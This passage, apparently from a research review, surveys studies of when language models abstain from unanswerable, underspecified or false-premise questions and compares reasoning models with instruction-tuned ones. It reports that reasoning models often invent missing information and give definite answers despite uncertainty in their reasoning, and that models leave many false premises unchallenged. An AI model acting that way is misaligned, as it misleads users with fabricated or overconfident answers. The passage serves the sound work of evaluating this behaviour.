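| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Australia make Sydney its capital? |
| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | My dog was prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should I give her? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants | How far is Springfield? |
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | What did the builders of Stonehenge call it? |
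| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won last week's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | Which is the best season? |

Only the first type is close to nonsense, and even there the premise can be plausible, as in the question about Sydney. Questions of the two underspecified types leave out needed information. In the other three types, the question makes sense and is complete, but there is no settled answer for the model to give.

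The researchers counted a response as abstention if it avoided a direct answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what made the question unanswerable. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded the responses, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

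Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of training for reasoning by comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing information, and many of their responses gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in the reasoning. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made its mathematics answers more accurate but did not make it abstain more often, and on one set of questions it abstained less.

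This comparison covers only two pairs of models, both from before mid-2025, and its clearest examples are mathematics and science problems with their context removed. It is therefore stronger evidence about how models handle missing information than about how they handle nonsense. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, a later comparison, found a slight difference in the opposite direction for false premises. Reasoning versions handled false claims a little better than ordinary versions, but they still failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims that were strongly presupposed.

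Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, that describes when a model should not give a definite answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, and precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly. This is more encouraging than Wagner's result, but precision depends on what share of the questions call for abstention. Model A in the invented example has a precision of 76% when half of the prompts are nonsense and only 3% when one in 100 is. The researchers regard the prompt as a practical aid that does not fix how models reason about uncertainty.

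Models that object to nonsense do not necessarily object to other flaws. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, such as one for a book printed in type larger than 12 points when the catalogue does not list type sizes. Other requests contradicted themselves, left out necessary details or asked for something the system could not do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the problem in 58% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each did so in 60%, although Claude scored 91% on BullshitBench and Gemini 37%. When models raised a problem, they usually identified it correctly, so most failures came from not raising it. Chen and colleagues also wrote a sound version of each request, but their main scores cover only the flawed ones, so they do not count false alarms.
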